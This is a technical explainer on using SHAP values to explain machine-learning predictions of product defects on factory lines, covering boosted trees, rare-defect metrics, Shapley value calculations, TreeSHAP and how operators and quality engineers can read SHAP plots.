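# Explaining factory defect predictions to quality engineers with SHAP

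## What does a defect model predict, and why does an engineer need a reason?

Manufacturers record many measurements as a product moves down a production line, and some use them to train machine-learning models that predict which products will fail a later check. The models that predict best are usually too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) explains their predictions one at a time. It divides each prediction among the measurements that went into it, so a quality engineer can see which measurements raised the estimated risk of failure and by how much. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, adapting a formula from game theory for dividing a group's gains among its members.

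### A line with a check after every step

SICK AG, a German manufacturer of industrial sensors, runs the kind of production line on which researchers have tried such models. *A Reference Process Model for Machine Learning Aided Production Quality Management* (Gerling, Schreier et al., 2020) describes how the product is built in steps, while test stations along the line measure it and compare the readings with set limits. All the readings go into a central database. A product outside the limits normally goes to a repair station, re-enters the line at an earlier step and is tested again. Products beyond repair are scrapped. Products that pass the intermediate tests but fail the last one are expensive, because by then the company has paid for every step.

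In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Quality Engineering in Manufacturing*, Ziekow, Schreier and colleagues (2019) trained a model on about 100 test readings from one production step at SICK (step A) to predict which products would fail the check after the next step (step B). All of these products had passed the existing limits at step A. If certain readings at A are associated with failure at B, engineers can tighten the limits at A and remove products with those readings before spending money on step B.

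A feature is one input to the model, such as a test reading, a machine setting or a batch number. The label is the outcome the model predicts, here "passed" or "failed" at step B. Training data are records of past products whose features and label the company already has. A training algorithm searches these records for patterns in the features that go with failure. The resulting model turns a new product's features into a score, often a probability of failure. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the model flags the product, meaning it predicts a later failure. A false alarm is a flagged product that would have passed, and a missed defect is an unflagged product that fails. Lowering the threshold catches more defects but also causes more false alarms.

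The gap between a reading and a failure can span several production steps. *Machine Learning-Based Analysis of Critical Process Parameters Influencing Product Quality Defects* (Rajasekaran, Turanoglu Bekar and colleagues, 2026) studies a foundry that casts powertrain parts for heavy vehicles. Machines there form the sand cores that give a casting its internal shape, and the features include sand temperature and gassing time during core making. The label may not arrive until final inspection, after workers have poured the metal, let it cool and machined the part. The researchers had to use production records to trace each defective casting back to the individual cores used to make it.

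Lines also differ in scale. A dataset that Bosch released for a public competition covers 1,184,687 parts, with 968 numerical features from 51 stations. Mangal and Kumar (2017), in *Using Big Data to Enhance the Bosch Production Line Performance*, counted 7,148 different routes through those stations.

### From one decision tree to a hundred

The studies at SICK, the foundry and Bosch all used models built from decision trees. A decision tree is a flow chart of comparisons. On a hypothetical line that seals sensor housings, the tree might first separate products with a sealing pressure below 4 bar from the rest. It might then split the low-pressure products by whether they went through an oven hotter than 180 °C. The splits continue until every product is in a final group, called a leaf. Each leaf has a number, which is the tree's score for all the products in it.

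To build the tree, the algorithm sorts the training products by one feature and tries every possible cut point. It does the same for the other features, keeps the cut that most improves the predictions, and then repeats the search inside each branch. *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library XGBoost, explains that, as a further safeguard, the algorithm penalizes each extra leaf and leaves out any branch whose gain is smaller than the penalty.

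Anyone can follow a small tree with a finger. Its weakness is instability. According to the textbook chapter *Ensemble Decision Tree Models*, a single tree's predictions can change noticeably after a slight change to the training data. Combining many trees generally gives more accurate and more stable predictions, and gradient boosting is one way of combining them. It builds the trees in sequence. After the first tree has made its rough predictions, the algorithm works out how far they are from the true labels and fits another tree to reduce the remaining error, then another to reduce what is still left. The model's score for a product x is the sum of the scores from all K trees:

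score(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

For a pass-or-fail label, the logistic function converts the sum into a probability. If three trees place a product in leaves with scores of −2.0, −1.5 and +0.7, the sum is −2.8 and the probability of failure is 1/(1 + e^2.8), or about 5.7%.

Mangal and Kumar's final model for the Bosch line uses 200 features and has 100 trees, each up to seven levels deep with as many as 128 leaves. Each part follows a path through every tree, which can take up to 700 comparisons in total. The same feature can appear in dozens of trees, each time with a different threshold and after different earlier comparisons, so no single number in the model gives that feature's effect. An engineer could print all 100 trees and still not know why the model flagged a particular part. In the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, Christoph Molnar would call only the simplest models,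 such as very short trees, "entirely interpretable", if any, and he notes that boosted ensembles do not count as interpretable.

Boosted trees are no longer the most accurate models for every kind of table. The company Prior Labs reported in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many other tables, have overtaken them on standard benchmarks. Those benchmarks draw training and test rows at random from the same pool. Factory data are often different, because products come in batches and the process changes over time. *Beyond IID* (2026), a comparison of 11 models on 142 datasets, found that tree-based and conventional deep-learning models still performed best on very large tables and on tables where the test rows belong to groups absent from the training data. TabPFN-3.5 has since matched them on grouped data of up to 100,000 rows.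 It has 220 million parameters, so switching to it would not give the engineer a model that is easier to understand.

### Rare defects and the trouble with accuracy

Defects are rare on a mature line because engineers have spent years removing their causes. *Failure Prediction in Production Line Based on Federated Learning* (2021) reports that 6,879 parts in the Bosch data failed, or 0.58%. At SICK, the failure rate fell further after the months covered by the training data, which Ziekow and colleagues attribute to the engineers' continuing improvements.

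Accuracy, the most familiar measure of a model, is the share of its predictions that are right. It can be misleading when defects are rare. Suppose a line makes 10,000 products, of which 100 (1%) are defective. A model that never flags anything is right about the 9,900 good products, so its accuracy is 99%, but it is useless because it finds no defects. A second model flags 200 products, 90 of them defective. It misses 10 defects and raises 110 false alarms, which makes 120 mistakes and an accuracy of 98.8%. The second model has the lower accuracy even though it finds 90% of the defects.

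Recall and precision describe the difference better. Recall is the share of real defects that the model flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 90 of 200, or 45%. So although the model is fairly good, more than half of its flags are false alarms.

On real production lines, too, a useless model can be almost as accurate as a very good one. In *Towards Cost-Optimal Zero-Defect Manufacturing in Injection Molding*, Greif, Ortner and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,183 moulded parts, 39 of them defective. A model that never flagged a part would have been 96.7% accurate. Their best model, averaged over 500 training runs, caught between 33 and 34 defects and raised about one false alarm. Its accuracy was 99.5%, less than three percentage points higher.

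Accuracy also gives missed defects and false alarms equal weight, although manufacturers don't consider them equally bad. Greif and colleagues assumed that a missed defect costs 200 times as much as a false alarm, because a faulty part may end up inside a larger assembly before anyone notices. With those costs, the cheapest threshold for flagging a part was 0.02, far below the customary 0.5. A factory that uses such a low threshold deliberately accepts extra false alarms, which its staff have to deal with.

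The foundry study shows how hard it can be to apply a paper's accuracy figure to a production line. Rajasekaran and colleagues discarded most of the good products before training and testing so that half of the remaining products were defective, a common way to handle rare defects. Their models then reached average accuracies between 54% and 66%, where tossing a coin would give 50%. On a line with 1% defects, a model that correctly classified 60% of good products and 60% of defective ones would raise 66 false alarms for every defect it caught.

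### Believing a flag and improving the process

Ziekow and colleagues give two reasons for explaining a model in quality management. An explanation can help people decide whether to trust the model's decisions, and it can point engineers to factors that help them understand and reduce failures. An explanation may serve one purpose well and the other badly. For example, Mangal and Kumar found that 4.7% of the 24,543 parts that went through station 32 on the Bosch line were defective, compared with an average of about 0.6% at the other stations. Very few parts go there, and they inferred that the station does some kind of reprocessing or post-processing. If it reworks parts that already had a problem, a visit to station 32 is a good reason to believe a prediction that the part is defective, but not a reason to change the station, since the problem began before the part arrived.

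The operator at the station has to quickly judge one flag at a time. Greif and colleagues warn that predictions without reasons can lead operators to rely on a model too much or dismiss it. Operators may want only a very short explanation. The process-control experts who reviewed the explanations in *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) consistently skipped the detailed breakdown and went straight to the recommendation.

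A quality engineer has more time and a harder task. At SICK, according to Gerling and colleagues, an engineer tracing a fault fetches the product's data, may question the production team, and considers the surroundings, such as the building's temperature or the angle of the sun at the time. The engineer then analyzes the data statistically to find the cause, sometimes using records of related products, and works with design and industrial engineers to change the part or the process. In interviews, quality engineers strongly requested a system that shows which feature values are associated with failures. They typically know little about machine learning, so they depend on a data scientist to train and supervise the models.

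The data scientist has another reason to want explanations: finding faults in the model itself. Molnar's chapter *Goals of Interpretability* mentions models that have learned shortcuts, such as relying on features that do not cause the outcome. On a production line, a model might rely on a batch number that happened to coincide with a week with many defects.

Quality engineers had tools for finding causes long before machine learning. Walter Shewhart developed the control chart at Bell Laboratories in the 1920s. It plots a measurement over time between limits that reflect the normal variation of the process, and engineers look for a cause when a point falls outside those limits. In a designed experiment, engineers vary several settings in a planned pattern and compare the results, which can show that a setting causes failures rather than merely accompanying them.

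Both tools become laborious when there are thousands of candidates and the harm comes from combinations of them. In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) studied 3,614 production parameters from 200 processes at a semiconductor plant. Only one had a correlation stronger than 0.25 with the yield, the share of chips that passed the final test. They trained boosted trees on the data, used SHAP to choose which processes to change and how, and then tested the changes in a field experiment.

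To judge a flag, an engineer needs a local explanation, an account of the model's output for one product. An engineer looking for something to change may prefer to start with global importance, a single score for how much a feature matters to the model over many products, because it sorts thousands of readings into one ranked list. But the usual global scores are averages, and Ziekow and colleagues point out that an average can hide a useful reading. A reading may stay within its good range for nearly every product and have little effect on those predictions, yet failure is almost certain when it leaves that range. Such a reading can rank low even though it would give the engineer a simple and reliable rule. SHAP produces a local explanation for each product but does not specify how to combine them across products.

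## How does SHAP divide one prediction among the measurements?

SHAP treats a prediction as the joint result of a product's measurements and divides it among them using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for teams of people.

### Sharing a team's gain

Suppose several players earn a sum of money together and need to divide it. They know how much each smaller group, or coalition, would have earned without the others. The players could join the team one at a time, with each receiving the amount by which their joining raises the total. These payments add up to the full sum, but they depend on the order. A player whose skill is useful only alongside a colleague's receives nothing if they join before the colleague and a great deal if they join after.

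Shapley's solution, which Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, dates to 1953, averages each player's payment over every possible order of arrival. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For player i the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

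Here φᵢ is player i's share and M is the number of players. S is a coalition without player i, and |S| is the number of players in it. The sum (Σ) runs over all such coalitions, including the empty one. v(S) is what S would earn, and v(S ∪ {i}) is what it would earn with player i, so the second bracket is the amount player i adds by joining.

The first bracket is a weight equal to the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before player i. The exclamation mark stands for a factorial, the number of ways to arrange that many things in a row (3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! = 1). M players can arrive in M! orders. The members of S can arrive before player i in |S|! orders, and the remaining players can follow in (M − |S| − 1)! orders, so the weight is the product of these two counts divided by M!. With three players, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each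 coalition of one other player and 1/3 for the coalition of both.

### From players to features

*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) applied the formula to single predictions. The players are the features, each with its value for the product being explained. The gain is the model's prediction for that product minus its prediction with no information about the product. In SHAP, this no-information prediction is the base value, the model's average output over a sample of products called the background data. If the base value is 2% and the model gives a product a 50% risk of failure, SHAP divides the difference of 48 percentage points among the features.

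The formula also needs a prediction for every coalition, meaning every set of features the model might be given while the rest are missing. Most trained models cannot run with arbitrary inputs missing. Štrumbelj and Kononenko at first retrained the model for each coalition, using only the features in it. By 2010 they could keep the original model by filling in the missing features with many different values and averaging the predictions. They gave every possible value equal weight, however rare it was in practice.

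SHAP software usually takes the fill-in values from the background data instead. To find the prediction for a coalition S, it copies a background product, overwrites the features in S with the flagged product's values, and runs the model on this hybrid. It repeats this for all R background products and takes the average:

f(S) = (1/R) × Σ model(flagged product's values for S, background product's values for the rest)

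The gain of coalition S is v(S) = f(S) − f(∅), where ∅ is the empty coalition and f(∅) is the base value. A package manual from the R Project suggests a background sample of 50 to 500 rows from the training data.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gave SHAP its name and general theory. It showed that six existing explanation methods share a form, a starting value plus one number per feature, and proposed Shapley's formula as the right way to choose the numbers. Their earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), presents the approach as an extension of Štrumbelj's. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages over fill-in values that are likely given the known ones, but they often simplify it by treating features as independent, which matters when features are correlated.

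### A flagged housing, worked through

Suppose the model for the hypothetical line that seals sensor housings has three features: oven temperature, air humidity and conveyor speed. It predicts a 50% risk of failure for every housing that goes through a hot oven in humid air and 0% for all others. The background data are 100 housings. The oven was hot for 8 of them, and the air was humid for 20, including 4 of the 8. The model now flags a new housing that went through a hot oven in humid air.

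With no features known, the estimate is the average risk for the 100 background housings, unchanged. Four of them have a 50% risk and the rest have none, so this average, the base value, is 2%. With only the temperature known, the calculation sets the oven temperature to hot for all 100 housings and leaves their humidity unchanged. The 20 humid ones then have a 50% risk, so the average is 10%. With only the humidity known, the calculation sets the air to humid for all 100 housings and leaves their oven temperature unchanged. The 8 from a hot oven then have a 50% risk, so the average is 4%. With both known, the estimate is 50%. Conveyor speed never changes the model's output, so adding it to a coalition doesn't change the estimate.

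Three features can become known in six orders. The table gives the change in the estimate, in percentage points, as each feature becomes known.

| Order | Temperature | Humidity | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, humidity, speed | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Temperature, speed, humidity | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Speed, temperature, humidity | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Humidity, temperature, speed | 46 | 2 | 0 |
| Humidity, speed, temperature | 46 | 2 | 0 |
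| Speed, humidity, temperature | 46 | 2 | 0 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **27** | **21** | **0** |

Shapley's formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For temperature, the weighted sum over the four coalitions is 1/3 × 8 + 1/6 × 46 + 1/6 × 8 + 1/3 × 46 = 27 points. The SHAP values sum to 48 points, which equals the rise from 2% to 50%.

Simpler methods do not divide the 48-point rise correctly. If an engineer makes one feature unknown at a time, the estimate falls by 46 points without the temperature and by 40 without the humidity, which adds up to 86, more than the whole rise. If the engineer instead starts from the base value and adds each feature on its own, the estimate rises by 8 points with the temperature and by 2 with the humidity, which leaves 38 unexplained.

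Removing one feature at a time can also miss a cause. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example of the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its two inputs is 1. Hiding either input leaves the answer unchanged, so the method gives both inputs zero credit. Similarly, if a model flags a product when either of two pressure sensors reads low, and both read low, neither sensor would get any credit. Shapley's formula also counts the case where both inputs are unknown. The chance of a true result is then 3/4, and each input receives half of the remaining 1/4.

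SHAP values depend on the background data as well as on the model. If the engineer uses only the 20 humid housings as background, the base value rises to 10%, because 4 of the 20 went through a hot oven. Temperature then receives all 40 points of the rise to 50%, and humidity receives none, because every background housing was in humid air too. Both explanations are correct, but the original compares the flagged housing with the line's usual output, while the new one compares it with other housings from humid days.

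### Main effects and interactions

Most of the risk in the example comes from the combination of heat and humidity, but the values of 27 and 21 do not reveal this. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, introduced SHAP interaction values to separate the effect of a combination from the effects of its parts. For features i and j, the calculation starts with the amount that the pair adds beyond what the two add separately:

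∇ᵢⱼ(S) = f(S ∪ {i, j}) − f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S ∪ {j}) + f(S)

For temperature and humidity this is 50 − 10 − 4 + 2 = 38 points, whether or not the conveyor speed is known. In general the amount can vary with the other known features, so the method takes a weighted average over all coalitions S that contain neither i nor j:

Φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 2)! / (2 × (M − 1)!) ] × ∇ᵢⱼ(S)

The 2 in the denominator splits the interaction equally between the two features. In the example, S can be empty or contain only the conveyor speed. Each case has a weight of 1/4, so Φ is 1/4 × 38 + 1/4 × 38 = 19 points for each feature. A feature's main effect is its SHAP value minus its interactions, which gives 27 − 19 = 8 points for temperature and 21 − 19 = 2 points for humidity. The two main effects and the 38-point interaction again sum to 48.

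Štrumbelj and Kononenko justify equal shares on the grounds that an interaction would not exist without every feature involved. People with no special training seem to find this natural. Lundberg, Erion and Lee showed 34 online participants a small decision tree in which a patient's risk score rose from 20 to 80 when fever and cough occurred together. When asked to divide the 60 points between the symptoms, participants most often split them equally. The study was small, and because the two symptoms had identical roles in the tree, it supports the treatment of interactions more than the whole formula.

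A feature's main effect depends on the background data, though it is easy to misread as the effect the feature has by itself. In the example, temperature has a main effect of 8 points, even though the model gives no risk to a housing from a hot oven in dry air. This is because 20 of the 100 background housings were in humid air, so a hot oven raises the average risk even when the flagged housing's humidity is unknown.

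Interactions among three features are harder to interpret from pairwise values. Suppose the estimate stays the same until three conditions are all known, then rises by 12 points. Each feature's SHAP value is 4 points. The formula for pairs gives each feature 3 points for each of its two interactions, 6 in total, which leaves a main effect of −2 points. The values still sum to 12, but the main effects are negative even though no feature in this example lowers the risk. For such cases, *Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) presents a fast way to calculate interactions among any number of features in tree models.

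### Why use this formula and not another?

Lundberg and Lee's main argument for Shapley's formula is that it has three properties that together, they hold, no other division has.

Local accuracy means that the base value and the SHAP values add up to the model's output for the product. In the example, 2 + 27 + 21 + 0 = 50.

Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets no credit. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) gives a more useful version of this property, in which a feature that never changes the output, whatever else is known, has a SHAP value of zero. Conveyor speed meets this condition, so its SHAP value is zero.

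Consistency means that a feature's SHAP value must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition.

An older method for trees, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee call the Saabas method, lacks consistency. It follows a case down the tree and credits each split's feature with the change in the average prediction at that split. It therefore uses only the order in which the tree splits on the features. In the fever-and-cough tree, the score is 80 with both symptoms and 0 otherwise, and the tree splits on fever first. For a patient with both symptoms, the Saabas method credits fever with 20 points and cough with 40. Suppose the model now adds 10 points for any patient with a cough, and the new tree splits on cough first. Cough matters more than before, and its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35, but its Saabas credit falls from 40 to 25.

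The uniqueness theorem in Lundberg and Lee's paper states that only Shapley's formula has all three properties, but the theorem also needs a symmetry condition, which the paper omits. Symmetry means that two features get equal credit if they add the same amount to every coalition. Lundberg and Lee believed that it followed from consistency. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives as a counterexample a rule that removes features from the full set in one fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop. The rule has the three original properties. But suppose each of two features alone raises the output from 0 to 1, while both together raise it to 3. The features are interchangeable, so Shapley's formula gives each 1.5, but this rule gives 2 to the feature it removes first and 1 to the other.

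Van Batenburg proves that Shapley's formula is the only one possible if symmetry is added to the conditions and they apply only to features present in the input. The proof builds on a game-theory result that Peyton Young published in 1985. Van Batenburg also found that the weights printed in Lundberg and Lee's theorem can produce values that don't add up to the required total, and replaced them with the standard weights.

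The theorem assumes that an explanation gives each feature one number and that someone has already decided how to fill in unknown features. An engineer therefore cannot use it to choose the background data. It also does not show that the model is right. Štrumbelj and Kononenko trained a model on data in which no feature was related to the outcome. The model was bad because it learned patterns anyway, but their method explained it correctly by attributing its predictions to those irrelevant features.

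### Calculating SHAP values for many features

Each feature is either in a coalition or not, so M features form 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2^M coalitions. The review *Additive-feature-attribution methods* (2024) notes that an exact calculation needs a prediction for each one. Three features form 8 coalitions and ten form 1,024. The roughly 100 test readings at SICK would form about 1.3 × 10^30, far too many to evaluate individually.

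For models built from decision trees, an algorithm called TreeSHAP gets the exact answer without going through the coalitions separately. Its first version appeared in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017). For a single coalition in a single tree, the algorithm follows the flagged product's branch at each split on a known feature. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training products that went that way. The prediction for that coalition is the weighted average of the values at the leaves it reaches.

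TreeSHAP follows all the coalitions down the tree at once, tracking the proportion that reaches each branch. It tallies coalitions of different sizes separately because their weights in Shapley's formula differ. At each leaf, it calculates how much the leaf contributes to the SHAP value of each feature on the path. It can ignore other features there because they cannot affect whether a product reaches that leaf. A boosted model's score is the sum of its trees' scores, so each feature's SHAP value for the whole model is the sum of its SHAP values for the individual trees.

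The number of steps is proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the greatest depth. For Mangal and Kumar's Bosch model, with 100 trees of up to 128 leaves and seven levels, the product is about 630,000, while the model's 200 features have about 1.6 × 10^60 coalitions. Lundberg, Erion and Lee reported explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 in 0.08 seconds.

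This version of TreeSHAP needs no separate background data because it uses the counts of training products stored in the tree. Another version compares the flagged product with each background product and averages the results; Lundberg, Erion and colleagues used 200 background products in their experiments. The SHAP software library offers both, and they can disagree. If the model for the sensor housings were a tree that split on humidity first and was trained on the 100 background housings, the version based on stored counts would give temperature and humidity 24 points each instead of 27 and 21. An engineer comparing explanations from two systems should check that they use the same version, and should also check the units, because TreeSHAP normally explains the model's raw score (in log-odds) and not the probability.

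Other kinds of model, such as neural networks, need a different approach. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, works with any model because it only needs the model's predictions. It adapts LIME, an earlier method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour near it. Kernel SHAP describes each coalition as a row of ones and zeros, with 1 for a known feature and 0 for an unknown one, and calculates the model's average prediction for it. It then fits a formula that starts at the base value and adds a fixed number of points for each known feature, with the requirement that the points for all features sum to the full gain. The fit gives each coalition the weight

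(M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. LIME's weights were a matter of judgement, while Lundberg and Lee derived these so that the fitted points would be the SHAP values. The largest weights go to coalitions with almost no features or almost all of them. In the three-feature example, all six coalitions that are neither empty nor complete have a weight of 1/3, and the best fit is 27, 21 and 0 points. With many features, the software uses a sample of the coalitions, and the results are estimates.

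Permutation sampling is based on the idea of players arriving in order. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's version draws a random order of the features and a random set of fill-in values. It then makes two predictions that differ only in whether the feature being explained is known, records the difference, and repeats. The average difference approaches the SHAP value as the repetitions increase. They calculated that, in the worst case, about 65,000 samples per feature would put 99% of the estimates within one percentage point of the true value. In their tests, about 1,000 were enough for a reasonably small error. Adding features does not change the number of samples each one needs, but it does increase the total work. Explaining one prediction from a boosted model with 279 features took more than an hour on a laptop of the time.

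Newer software uses each random order twice. The R function *permshap* starts with all features known, makes them unknown one at a time, and then makes them known again in the same sequence. Removing a feature first is equivalent to adding it last, so the two passes correspond to opposite orders of arrival. Together they take 2p coalition predictions for p features. In the sensor-housing example, one pair of opposite orders is enough to give the exact SHAP value for temperature. Temperature gets 8 points if it arrives before humidity and 46 if it arrives after, for an average of 27.

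*Shapley Values* (2025) proves that such pairing always gives exact results if the model has no interactions among more than two features, and that the same is true of a paired form of Kernel SHAP. In a two-feature interaction, whichever feature arrives later gets all the credit, so averaging an order with its reverse gives each feature half. This doesn't work for three features. In the earlier example of a 12-point rise that needs three conditions, the last feature to arrive gets all 12 points, so one order and its reverse give the first and last features 6 points each and the middle one nothing. The correct values are 4 points each, and averaging over more random orders brings the estimates closer to them.

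## How should an operator read the plots?

A waterfall plot or a force plot explains one prediction, which is what an operator with a flagged product needs. The bar chart, beeswarm and scatter plot combine many products and are more useful to a quality engineer looking for patterns. All five plots show SHAP values in the units of the model's output, which for many tree models are not percentages.

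### Log-odds

The odds of failure are the probability of failure divided by the probability of passing. A product with a 20% risk has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A 50% risk has log-odds of 0, and smaller risks have negative log-odds. A boosted model's raw score is in log-odds, and SHAP explains that score by default for XGBoost classifiers, according to the *waterfall plot* guide in its documentation.

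Adding 1 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 2.72. What that does to the probability depends on where the product started.

| Risk before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after adding 1 | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −3.89 | −2.89 | 5.3% |
| 10% | −2.20 | −1.20 | 23% |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.20 | 96% |

A contribution of +1 in log-odds raises one product's predicted defect risk from 2% to about 5% and another's from 50% to 73%, but the bar is the same length in both cases. Operators need to see the starting and final risks as percentages to know whether the contribution matters.

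The base value causes a similar problem. When a plot uses log-odds, the base value is the average of the log-odds, and converting it to a percentage does not give the average risk. Suppose the model gives half the background products a 1% risk and the other half a 50% risk. Their average risk is 25.5%, but their average log-odds convert to about 9%. The version of TreeSHAP that uses background data can avoid both problems by explaining the probability itself, as in the sensor-housing example.

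### One product: the waterfall and force plots

A waterfall plot has one row for each feature, with the product's reading in grey beside the feature's name. The running total starts at the base value at the bottom and ends at the model's output for the product at the top. A feature that raised the output has a red bar pointing right, and one that lowered it has a blue bar pointing left. For the flagged sensor housing, the total starts at 2%, conveyor speed leaves it unchanged, humidity raises it to 23%, and temperature raises it to 50%.

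The software sorts the rows by the size of their SHAP values, with the largest at the top, so their order does not show a sequence of events. The model's estimate from humidity alone was 4%, so the running total of 23% is not a prediction.

Operators may also mistake the length of a bar for the amount the risk would fall if they corrected that reading. Subtracting the 27 points for temperature leaves 23%, but the model predicts a risk of 0% for a housing from a cooler oven. In the guide's example from an income model, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers one person's estimated chance of earning more than $50,000. The waterfall plot cannot show what a different gain would do. That takes a scatter plot of many people, which shows that a small gain lowers the estimate more than no gain does.

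A waterfall plot shows why a part's predicted risk differs from the base value, which is the model's average output, but whether the part is flagged depends on the threshold. Greif and colleagues used a threshold of 2% on a line where 3.3% of the parts were defective. If the model's average output there were also about 3.3%, the model would flag a part with a risk of 2.5% even though the part's SHAP values added up to less than zero. The operator would see a warning above mostly blue bars, which represent features that lower the predicted risk. The plot would be correct because the part is safer than average, but the part would still be flagged because its risk is above 2%.

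The plot has ten rows by default. If the model has more features, SHAP groups the ones with the smallest SHAP values in the bottom row. If the model uses hundreds of similar readings, this row's combined value can be larger than that of any named feature.

A force plot puts the same numbers on one horizontal axis. Red segments show features that raise the output, blue segments show features that lower it, and the two colours meet at the prediction. To save space, SHAP labels a feature only if its absolute SHAP value is more than 5% of the sum of all the absolute values, so an unlabelled segment is small but not zero. An optional setting relabels the axis in probabilities but keeps the segment lengths in log-odds, so the distance from 2% to 5.3% is the same as the distance from 50% to 73%.

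### Many products: the bar chart and the beeswarm

The same calculation can explain the predictions for all 100 background housings. The model uses only two readings, so there are four kinds of housing. The table gives SHAP values in percentage points.

| Oven | Air | Housings | Temperature | Humidity | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Humid | 4 | +27 | +21 | 50% |
| Hot | Dry | 4 | +4 | −6 | 0% |
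| Cool | Humid | 16 | −3 | +1 | 0% |
| Cool | Dry | 76 | −1 | −1 | 0% |

The global bar chart described in SHAP's *bar plot* shows each feature's mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average over all the products after dropping the minus signs. For temperature this is (4 × 27 + 4 × 4 + 16 × 3 + 76 × 1)/100, or about 2.5 points. For humidity it is 2.0 points.

Temperature lowers the estimated risk slightly for 92 housings and raises it by 27 points for four, so it does not typically add 2.5 points. The bar shows neither the direction of the effect nor how unevenly it falls, so an engineer cannot tell from it whether high or low readings are the problem. The same function also draws a bar chart for a single product, in which the bars do have signs, so a reader should check which kind is on the screen. Another option draws separate bars for different groups, which an engineer could use to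 compare two machines or shifts.

A beeswarm plot has a row for each feature, and each row has a dot for every product. As SHAP's *beeswarm plot* explains, the dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value and its colour is the feature's reading, from blue for low to red for high. Dots with similar SHAP values pile up, so a thick part of the row means many products, not a strong effect. The temperature row for the housings would have a large blue pile just left of zero, four red dots at +4 and four more at +27.

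In a beeswarm plot, colour shows whether a feature's value is high or low, whereas in the waterfall plot red marks a feature that raised the output. A low sealing pressure that raised the risk of failure therefore appears in the beeswarm as a blue dot on the right, and someone who has just learned to treat red as bad will misread it.

The rows follow the same order as the bar chart, and by default only the top ten features appear. Because this order is based on an average, it can put a rare but large effect far down the list. Sorting by the largest absolute value brings rare effects to the top, but a single odd product can then determine the order. SHAP's *scatter plot* suggests the 95th percentile as a more robust choice. On a line with few defects, however, the 95th percentile may miss an effect confined to fewer than 5% of the products.

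### One feature: the scatter plot

A scatter plot shows how the SHAP value of one feature changes with its reading. Each dot is a product, with the reading on the horizontal axis and the SHAP value on the vertical axis. A light grey histogram along the bottom shows how common each reading is. A curve that climbs steeply where the histogram is nearly empty depends on very few products. SHAP draws products with a missing reading as grey ticks along the vertical axis.

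Vertical spread among dots at the same horizontal position is a sign of interactions. In the housing example, all the hot-oven housings have the same oven temperature, but four have a SHAP value of +4 for it and four have +27, because of the air. In a model without interactions, every product with a given reading would have the same SHAP value for it, and the dots would form a single curve.

Colouring the dots by a second feature can help explain the spread. If the engineer colours the housings by humidity, the humid ones (red) sit above the dry ones (blue) among the hot housings. Among the cool housings the order reverses, with the humid ones slightly lower. The software can also choose the second feature by looking for the strongest apparent interaction. Its choice is a guess, and several other features may contribute to the same spread.

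The dots can spread out in one unit but not in another. Suppose low pressure adds 1 to a model's log-odds whatever the other readings are. In log-odds, all the low-pressure products have the same SHAP value for pressure. In probabilities, low pressure adds about 3 points to a product with an otherwise 2% risk and 23 points to one at 50%, so the dots spread out. An engineer who sees an interaction should therefore check the units before looking for a physical explanation.

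The vertical axis shows how much each reading contributes to the model's prediction, not how often products failed. To see the actual failure rate for a given reading, the engineer needs a different plot, such as a histogram of the readings shaded by error rate.

### What a display for operators should add

None of these plots was designed for someone with a minute to decide what to do with a part. A display for operators can start with the estimated risk as a percentage, the usual risk on the line and the threshold for a flag. Below that, it can list the few readings that mattered most. For the flagged housing, the list might look like this, with invented readings:

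| Process step | Reading | Range for good products | Effect on estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealing oven | 188 °C | 160–178 °C | Raised strongly |
| Assembly hall | 71% humidity | 35–60% | Raised strongly |
| Conveyor | 0.50 m/min | 0.45–0.55 m/min | None |

Engineering units matter because data scientists often rescale readings before training. An operator can check 188 °C against a gauge, but not a scaled value of 0.83. The range for good products shows whether a reading is unusual, which its SHAP value alone does not. A normal reading can have a positive SHAP value, and a reading outside its usual range can have a SHAP value of zero if the model doesn't use it.

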